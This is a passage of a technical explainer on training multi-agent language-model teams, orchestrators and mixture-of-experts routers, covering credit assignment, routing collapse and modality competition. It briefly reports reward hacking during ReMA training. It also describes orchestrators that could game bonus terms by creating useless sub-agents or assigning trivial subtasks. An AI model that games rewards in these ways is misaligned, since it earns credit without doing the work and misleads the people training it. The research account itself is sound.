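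The third change addresses a side effect of the others, which is that longer exchanges give the reasoner more chances to continue from an early mistake. The untrained model rarely restarted by itself, so it first learned from examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

The influence and restart signals each have a weight of 0.1, so the final answer remains the main source of credit. The influence formula as printed would reward messages for having little influence, so its sign is worth checking before implementing it. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each ReMA turn with a separate reward model, but training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking.

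They then removed the changes one at a time, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| System | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained with GRPO | 16.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 48.6 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Dr. MAMR with the division by T | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Dr. MAMR without influence credit | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
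| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

The team did worse than the single model on all four tests without influence credit, and it didn't beat the single model on any of them with the division restored. So fixing either fault alone was not enough to make the second role worthwhile. Some of the gaps are only a few problems wide. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the difference between 20.0% and 13.3% is six correct answers instead of four.

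The repair also stabilised training. ReMA's reward dropped to zero after about 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not. With a 3-billion-parameter model, ReMA collapsed after 20 steps.

### Orchestrators that create sub-agents

In larger teams, an orchestrator decides how many sub-agents to create and what each should do. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training only the orchestrator and using frozen copies from earlier in training as the sub-agents. Training the sub-agents too would make credit assignment harder, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which of them did their jobs.

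Frozen sub-agents can't become lazy, but the orchestrator can stop using them and do everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. The reward therefore includes two bonuses:

reward = λ₁ · (bonus for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first bonus encourages the orchestrator to try parallel work. Alone, it would also encourage spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The second bonus counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks, so their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training. The reward then depends only on the quality of the result.

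*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey by a different Zhang, describes the first bonus as a reward for genuine speed-up. But according to Moonshot's report, it rewards creating sub-agents, which explains why the second bonus is needed. The survey found no principled way to decide when to reduce such bonuses, and designers tuned the weights by hand in every system it covered.

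Moonshot also limits critical steps, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the longest-running sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three sub-agents that take 10 steps each, the task uses 11 critical steps, although the total work is 31 steps. Splitting the same work into 26, 2 and 2 steps would raise the count to 27, so the limit favours an even division. Adding 20 useless sub-agents that each stop after one step would leave the count at 11. Such padding has no benefit under this measure but isn't penalised, so a designer who pays for computation also needs a limit on total work.

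Running more sub-agents at once doesn't always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents simultaneously but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

Kimi says K2.5 can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Its successor, K2.6, allows up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Most academic methods in Zhang's survey trained on runs of about 100 decisions or fewer. A single final reward gives less information about each decision as the number of decisions grows, so results from these shorter runs may overstate how well credit assignment works in large teams.

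### When separate agents learn faster

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare one model that writes a whole answer with K agents that each write one part. They calculate how many training examples are enough to get within ε of the best possible average reward with high probability. Let d be the number of trainable parameters in the single model and dᵢ the number in agent i. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bounds are:

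- single model: d/ε²
- agents with independent subtasks: (largest dᵢ)/ε²
- agents whose subtasks depend on earlier parts: K² · (sum of all dᵢ)/ε²

If four agents split the parameters equally and their subtasks are independent, the upper bound on the number of examples they need is a quarter of the single model's. If the subtasks are dependent, the bound is 16 times the single model's, because an early agent's errors can spread to later ones. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that learning is slower.

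A designer can also treat dependent subtasks as independent and accept some error. If the separate rewards can differ from the true one by up to α, ε² becomes (ε − 2α)². With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the agents need 2.8 times as many examples as they would with a perfect split. Compared with the single model, four equal agents would need about 30% fewer examples, and two would need about 40% more.

Su and Wu also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math. Separate agents learned faster than a single model when the task joined several unrelated questions, but the single model learned faster when one agent had to think and the next had to solve, which is how ReMA divides its work. The analysis favors teams in one respect, because it gives each agent a reward for its own part, which a shared reward doesn't provide.

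### Discussion among copies of one model

Many teams consist of untrained copies of one model that discuss a question and then vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, call this debate, but it has no judge and nobody gains by winning. They tested ten copies over three rounds. In the second and third rounds, each copy saw the answers and brief reasoning of the other nine. In a control, ten copies revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's, then voted. The table also includes one model that gave a single, longer answer:

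| Test and model | One model | Ten revising alone | Ten in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 18.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

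Discussion did worse than separate revision in all six cases, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The single model beat the discussion in four cases, using at most about 1,500 tokens per problem, while the discussion used at least 17,000. But the single model did much worse for Qwen on GSM-Hard, a math test with awkward numbers, so one longer answer can't always replace several attempts.

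The copies tended to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. Qwen copies did this 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After discussion, an average of 90.1% of them agreed, compared with 81.7% after separate revision, but they were less accurate. On GSM-Hard, Ministral copies that had a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others. In 96 of the 100 attempts in which Ministral succeeded through separate revision but failed through discussion, at least one copy had been right in the first round.

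Copies of Qwen scored higher on GSM-Hard when shown reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than when shown their teammates' reasoning (58.8%). Some of the unrelated arithmetic may have helped, but the teammates' reasoning wasn't adding much. The models were small, and larger or newer ones may discuss better, though a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the majority even more often.

### Checking that the team is worth having

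The most direct way to test whether a member contributes is to replace it and score the final answers again. An untrained copy of the model is a better replacement than blank messages when the member has to produce a required part of the output. ReMA's reasoner, for example, has to state the final answer, so blanking its messages would ruin the score even if the planner had solved the whole problem. If the score stays the same with the untrained copy, training that member has added nothing the team needs. A designer should also replace members in pairs, because two that can do each other's work will both look useless when replaced one at a time.

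A team whose members all contribute may still perform worse than a single model given the same amount of computation. ReMA, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 52.0 over seven math benchmarks, against 55.1 for a single model trained with GRPO. Dr. MAMR scored 58.4, but that comparison doesn't control for the number of tokens each system uses.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single models with teams that use the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, single models consistently matched or beat teams. The paper's theoretical explanation is that a message can't contain more information about the problem than its sender had, and usually contains less, whereas a single model keeps everything in one context. This argument is weaker when the material is too long for one model to handle well.

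Teams win some fair comparisons with single models. *PACE* (2026), an audit of published results, compares teams with a single model that samples several answers and picks the most common. At similar computation, a form of debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than the single model, and a mixture of agents, in which a model combines several agents' answers, scored 2.7 points higher. These wins were the exception in the audit. In another set of comparisons, teams won 42% of the time against a model that answered once, but only 25% of the time against a model that could sample and vote. The single-model baselines in that set used the best of several reported scores, which makes the teams look somewhat worse than they are.

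The baseline can also change how valuable a large team appears. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6 alone and 78.4 with sub-agents. But a single agent that kept its own context from filling up during a long search scored 74.9, so most of the gain was available without a team. If the team is meant to save time, it may reasonably use more total computation, and the right comparison is at equal elapsed time.

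A comparison at equal computation has to count the text that models read as well as the text they write. When copies of Qwen discussed GSM-Hard problems, they wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem, almost the same as when they revised alone, but the number of tokens they read rose from about 3,100 to 15,800.

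## Keeping every expert in use when a router chooses among them

Running every member of a team on every problem takes a lot of computation. A mixture-of-experts model needs less because it runs only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, on each input. A small network called the router picks which ones to run. An expert that the router rarely picks can contribute as little as a lazy agent, because it gets too little training to become useful.

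### What a mixture-of-experts layer does

In a language model, the layer handles each token separately:

1. The router gives every expert a score, or logit, q.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add to 1. Expert i gets e^(qᵢ) divided by the sum of e^q over all experts.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, which is called top-k routing, and usually rescales those probabilities to add to 1.
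4. Only these experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the rescaled probabilities.

With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Under top-2 routing, the first two experts run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Experts often run on different chips that have to wait for each other, so many designs limit how many tokens each expert may take. If 1,000 tokens each choose two of eight experts, an even share is 250 tokens per expert. A capacity factor of 1.25 sets the limit at 312, and the layer drops any assignments beyond that. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out that a factor of 2, a common choice, leaves at least half the capacity unused and doesn't rule out overflow. Newer "dropless" methods process uneven loads without dropping assignments.

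### How use and training reinforce each other

An expert's gradient is proportional to the weight the router gives it. If two experts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first learns nine times as fast from the same error. Its predictions improve more, so the router, which trains on the same loss, raises its weight further. When the router sends each token only to the k experts with the highest weights, the other experts learn nothing from that token. A small random lead at the start can therefore grow until a few experts receive nearly all the tokens.

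*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes this routing collapse, which leaves most experts undertrained, from computational imbalance, which slows the model down by loading chips unevenly. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds that once the model is in use, idle experts waste the chips that hold them.

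### How long a neglected expert takes to recover

In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) calculated how long a router takes to return to a neglected expert that has become the better choice, perhaps because the training data changed.

Take two experts, and let x be the probability of the neglected one. Its advantage A is the rate at which the loss falls as probability moves to it from the other expert. Gradient descent changes the logits, though, and x responds to its logit with a slope of x(1 − x). The neglected expert's logit therefore rises at a rate of A·x(1 − x), the other's falls at the same rate, and the gap between them changes at 2A·x(1 − x). Turning that change back into a probability brings in the slope a second time:

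dx/dt = 2A·x²(1 − x)²

When x is tiny, both factors are tiny. Some other training rules, such as entropic mirror descent, change each probability in proportion to its current size. They have only one softmax factor, so dx/dt = A·x(1 − x). With A constant, these are the times to return to a probability of one half:

| Starting probability | Two softmax factors | One softmax factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6/A | 2.2/A |
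| 0.01 | 54/A | 4.6/A |
| 0.001 | 506/A | 6.9/A |

Under ordinary gradient descent, an expert whose probability of being chosen is ten times smaller takes roughly ten times as long to recover. Keeping that probability from getting very small therefore takes much less training than raising it again afterward.

With three or more experts, a neglected expert's recovery also depends on how the favoured experts perform relative to each other. Suppose the leading expert has 80% of the probability, the runner-up has almost all the rest, and the leader is doing worse than the runner-up. Training lowers the leader's logit and raises the runner-up's. Under softmax, each expert's share depends on all the logits, so as the leader's logit falls, the neglected expert's share grows even if its own logit hardly moves. While this lasts, the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/x. If the leader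 is doing better than the runner-up, the same effect shrinks the neglected expert's share.

### Why collapse can last through a training run

Xu and colleagues also studied experts that learn alongside the router, using a simplified model where each expert is a single adjustable output and every input has the same target. If the experts learn slowly enough, then over any fixed stretch of training the router behaves almost as if they weren't learning. The router can then move nearly all its probability to the few experts whose outputs best match the target.

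But if the experts learn at any positive rate, every expert keeps a nonzero probability in the limit. As the combined output approaches the target, the error shrinks, and so does the gradient that lowers the neglected experts' logits. Those logits settle at finite values, so softmax still gives each expert a positive probability.

This limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because "some probability" can be negligible. The proof guarantees an expert that starts at probability p at least

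p / (p + e^(2C)(1 − p))

where C is inversely proportional to the experts' learning rate. For an expert that starts at 1/8 with C = 5, the guarantee is about 6 in a million. Halving the learning rate doubles C and lowers the guarantee to about 3 in ten billion. The actual probability may be much higher, but once the error has gone, there is no gradient left to raise it. A real training run may also stop long before the limit, while the router is still concentrated on a few experts.

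### A recovery test in a Transformer

To test recovery in a real network, Xu and colleagues trained a six-layer language model on news stories. Each layer had eight experts with top-2 routing and no balancing loss or router noise. They suppressed one expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps, then set its average probability to between 0.5% and 4% and released it.

Two copies of the model continued training from the same state on the same batches. One trained normally. In the other, the researchers replaced the router's gradients for the released expert and a leading rival with the average of the two, but only for the class of stories on which the released expert had the highest probability. Those stories could then no longer directly shift the router's preference between the two experts. An expert counted as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two consecutive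 checks, 64 steps apart.

| Average probability at release | Recovered within 1,024 steps, normal training | Recovered, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 2% | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 4% | 85.9% | 81.3% |

Experts took an average of 796 steps to recover with normal training and 44 steps longer with averaged gradients (95% confidence interval 31 to 58), counting those that never recovered as taking 1,024 steps. In runs with a capacity factor of 1.25, the delay was 59 steps.

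The experiment shows that recovery depends partly on the router getting different gradients for different experts, but it doesn't test the predicted recovery times. By the two-expert formula, going from 0.5% to 5% should take about 34 times as long as going from 4% to 5%, or 10 times as long with one softmax factor. Most of the experts that started at 0.5% hadn't recovered when the runs ended, so the results fit either prediction. Top-2 routing also makes recovery harder than in the formula, where both experts run on every input. With rescaled weights, an expert outside the top two for a token gets no direct gradient from it, however well the expert would have handled it.

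### Remedies and what they cost

The standard remedy is a balancing loss, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) writes as

λ · n · (sum over experts of fᵢPᵢ)

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is its average probability. The shares are counts and have no gradient, so training lowers the loss by reducing the probabilities of busy experts. If λ is too large, the model sends tokens to less suitable experts just to even out the load, which harms the main task.

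A low balancing loss doesn't prove that the load is even, because, as *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes, balanced routing doesn't minimise it. For example, if a router sends each token to one of two experts, equal loads and equal average probabilities give a loss of 1 before multiplying by λ. Suppose instead that the router gives expert A a probability just above 0.5 for three-quarters of the tokens and gives expert B a probability near 1 for the rest. Expert A then receives 75% of the tokens, but its average probability over all tokens is only about 0.375, so the loss falls to about 2(0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.625) = 0.875. Designers should therefore log the loads as well as the loss.

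Bias adjustment balances the load without interfering with the task's gradients. It adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k choice. After every batch, it lowers the biases of overloaded experts by a small fixed step and raises those of underloaded ones. Bias adjustment alone may not be enough. According to *Slicing and Dicing*, the Chinese company DeepSeek found that models with only bias adjustment did worse than models with a balancing loss, and that combining bias adjustment with a weaker balancing loss worked better. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), the usual bias rule also failed to keep the load balanced. The remedy was to make each step proportional to the imbalance, keep the average bias at zero and cap the size of each bias.

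Capacity limits stop a popular expert from taking every token, but dropping its excess tokens doesn't train the other experts. When Xu and colleagues used a capacity limit without a balancing loss, it discarded about 35% of assignments. Recovery was not visibly faster, averaging 811 steps with the limit and 796 without it.

Adding random noise to the scores gives neglected experts an occasional turn, but it also sends some tokens to worse experts. It works only while the gap between the experts' scores is small. With two experts and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to each score, an expert with a probability of 5% gets the higher score about 2% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets it about once in two million tokens.

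### How balanced totals hide collapse

Any remedy that balances total load can succeed while individual inputs stay locked to one expert. Suppose half the tokens come from sports stories and half from business stories. The router sends sports tokens to expert 1 with probability 99.9% and business tokens to expert 2 with the same probability. The load is even, and this may be the specialisation the designer wanted. But if expert 2 later becomes better than expert 1 at sports, the router still has only a 0.001 probability of choosing it for sports tokens, and needs a time of about 506/A to reach even odds, where A is expert 2's advantage on those tokens.

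Bias adjustment can't make the router more or less sensitive to the difference between the two topics. In logits, A leads by 6.9 on sports and trails by 6.9 on business. Adding 1 to A's bias makes it lead by 7.9 on sports and trail by 5.9 on business, but the difference between the topics remains 13.8. Xu and colleagues show that this holds for any bias shared by all inputs.

The entropy of the router's probabilities can distinguish the two kinds of concentration. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of experts. In the sports and business example, this number is about 1.01 for each token but 2 for the probabilities averaged over all tokens. A low number per token with a high overall number suggests specialisation, while low numbers for both indicate collapse. If both are high, the router may be treating every input alike.

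### When collapse doesn't lower accuracy

Bringing unused experts back into use doesn't always improve the model. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) trained a classifier with seven experts to recognise four emotions from text, speech and motion capture. All seven experts ran on every example, and there was no balancing loss. In one version, a simple weighted sum combined the three inputs before they reached the router and experts. In the other, each input first drew on the other two through attention.

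| | Weighted sum | With attention between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Effective experts per sample | 1.88 | 3.25 |
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| Range of accuracy over six seeds | 58.2–71.6% | 59.3–70.9% |

The weighted-sum version did collapse. In its most collapsed run, the router's first choice was one of the same two experts for 99.1% of the test samples, and three experts were never the first choice. Yet that run had the version's highest accuracy, 71.6%.

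The difference in accuracy was 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to +7.3, so a useful gain is still possible. The routing figures come from only three seeds per version, and attention changed both the experts' inputs and how the router chose among them. Still, the result makes sense for a training set of 3,838 samples. One or two experts may have had enough capacity to learn everything in it, and spreading the samples over more experts gives each one less to learn from.

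Collapse should matter more when the data are varied and plentiful enough that a few experts can't learn everything. A designer can check whether it matters by training the same model with fewer experts. If accuracy stays the same, the idle experts were wasting memory and possibly time, but collapse wasn't making the predictions worse.

### When one kind of input stops another from being learned

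A similar collapse can happen in networks that have no router but combine several kinds of input, such as image and sound. Typically each kind of input has its own encoder, which turns it into features, and one classifier makes a prediction from all the features. The encoders share one loss, so the encoder that learns fastest can remove the error that the others need to learn from.

Suppose the classifier adds a score from the sound to a score from the image and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. At the start both scores are 0, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and the gradient on each score has size 0.5. If the sound score reaches 5 on its own, the probability is 0.993 and the gradient on the image score is only 0.007. The image encoder then learns about 75 times more slowly, even though it has not improved. A GAN's generator trained with the original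 loss gets stuck in a similar way when the discriminator is too confident.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that this can happen in a simplified network with two inputs. For each class, the network learns features only from the input that happens to better match its encoder's random starting weights. This reduces accuracy because, in their model, each input is sometimes too weak to identify the class alone. They also trained a real network to classify items from images and text together. Its image encoder scored zero on some classes that an image-only network had partly learned.

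Other experiments show the same loss of ability. On CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions, *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) reports that vision reached 53.4% accuracy when trained alone but stayed below 48% when trained jointly with sound. In *SiMO* (2026), an object detector trained on both laser scans and camera images did worse than one trained on laser scans alone. *RollingQ* (2025) reports a feedback loop, much like a router's, in networks that combine inputs through attention. As attention to the sound increased, the sound encoder received larger gradients than the image encoder.

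The shared error may not be the only cause of collapse. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes it to neurons in the shared part of the network that mix features from different inputs. The paper proposes using the inputs that survive to retrain those that collapsed.

### Whether balancing the inputs helps

Many methods slow down the stronger input's encoder by shrinking its gradient. In *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026) also enlarge the gradient of the weaker input's encoder. To identify the weaker input, they train a simple classifier on each encoder's features, without letting the classifier's gradient reach the encoder. This measures what each encoder has learned, independently of how much the joint prediction relies on it.

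| Training on CREMA-D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 61.6% |
| Enlarge the weaker input's gradient | 62.7% |
| Shrink the stronger input's gradient | 69.1% |
| Both | 71.5% |

The same combination can do harm. On AVE, a set of videos with sound, it raised the score by 0.7 points with pretrained encoders but lowered it by 4.6 when the encoders were trained from random weights on only about 4,000 samples. Enlarging the weaker gradient on its own helped slightly in both cases, so the damage came from holding back an encoder that had barely learned anything. The choice of optimiser also matters, because Adam rescales each step, which cancels most of the enlargement.

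Vo and colleagues describe the enlargement as fading out as the inputs become balanced, but the printed formula divides each input's shortfall by the largest gap between inputs. With two inputs, the weaker one therefore gets nearly the full enlargement whether the gap is 1 point or 30, so the formula is worth checking before use.

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) reports that none of six balancing methods reliably beat ordinary joint training on two sets of opinion videos. With sound and video on the smaller set, all six did worse than joint training, by 1.2 to 7.6 points. Training each encoder separately before joining them beat ordinary joint training by 0.2 to 1.4 points in all four comparisons that included text, but did 3.5 points worse on sound and video.

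They attribute this to the methods estimating an input's importance from how quickly it reduces the training loss rather than how much it helps on new examples. On the opinion videos, text carries most of the information, so strengthening the other inputs can add little. Vo and colleagues found no clear gain on the smaller set either. On CREMA-D, however, vision did much better alone than in joint training, so there was visual information to recover. Training on each input alone is therefore a sensible test before trying to balance them.

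The order of training also matters. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), Meta researchers trained models on a total of a trillion tokens and varied how long they trained on text before adding images. Models that started on images later did worse on most visual tasks. They had also seen fewer images, so the researchers ran a second comparison that gave every model the same amount of image training. After a longer text-only phase, the weights reserved for images produced weaker activations and the models attended less to image tokens.

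These models sent text and image tokens through separate feed-forward networks, which amounts to a router with a fixed rule. This improved results on both text and images compared with sharing all the weights. It also guaranteed that the image network received every image token, but the rest of the model could still learn to rely on text instead.
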